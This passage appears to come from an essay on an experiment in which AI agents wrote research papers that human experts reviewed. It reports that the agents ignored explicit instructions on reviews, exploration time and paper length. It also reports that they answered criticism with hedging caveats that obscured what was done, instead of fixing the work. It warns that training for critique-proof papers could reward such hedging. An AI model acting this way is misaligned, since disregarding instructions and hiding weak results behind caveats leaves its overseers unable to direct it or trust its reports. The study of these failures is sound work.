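Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the network without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. A critic could state this flaw in a sentence, and a reader could confirm it by comparing the experiments with the conclusion. David Africa's main complaint about the personas paper is harder to put in a critique. Africa found the choice of methods "bizarre" and thought the results clearly came from choices made after the fact. No single line of the paper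 is false, and a reviewer needs a sense of what a sensible researcher would have tried to see the problem.

Criticism did not improve the agents' work either. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the experiment, reports that the agents responded to negative feedback by adding caveats to their existing findings, and kept to unpromising directions. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They also ignored explicit instructions about how often to get reviews from AI tools, how long to spend exploring, and how long the paper could be.

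Adding a caveat is an easy way to answer a critique, because it makes the criticised sentence harder to fault without improving the research. It also makes the paper harder to read. Africa described the text as "heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done and found", and Nguyen could not quickly separate what mattered from the noise. Training a model to write papers that attract no valid critique could produce more of this hedging, because a rater who checks objections one at a time might find no fault in a paper that says almost nothing.

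Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers' own work on the same questions might have made them less patient with a different approach. But that work also taught them which experiments were worth running and what a real finding would look like, and they used this standard to reject research worse than their own. Reviewers would have no such standard for research better than their own, and the field has no program that could check it for them.
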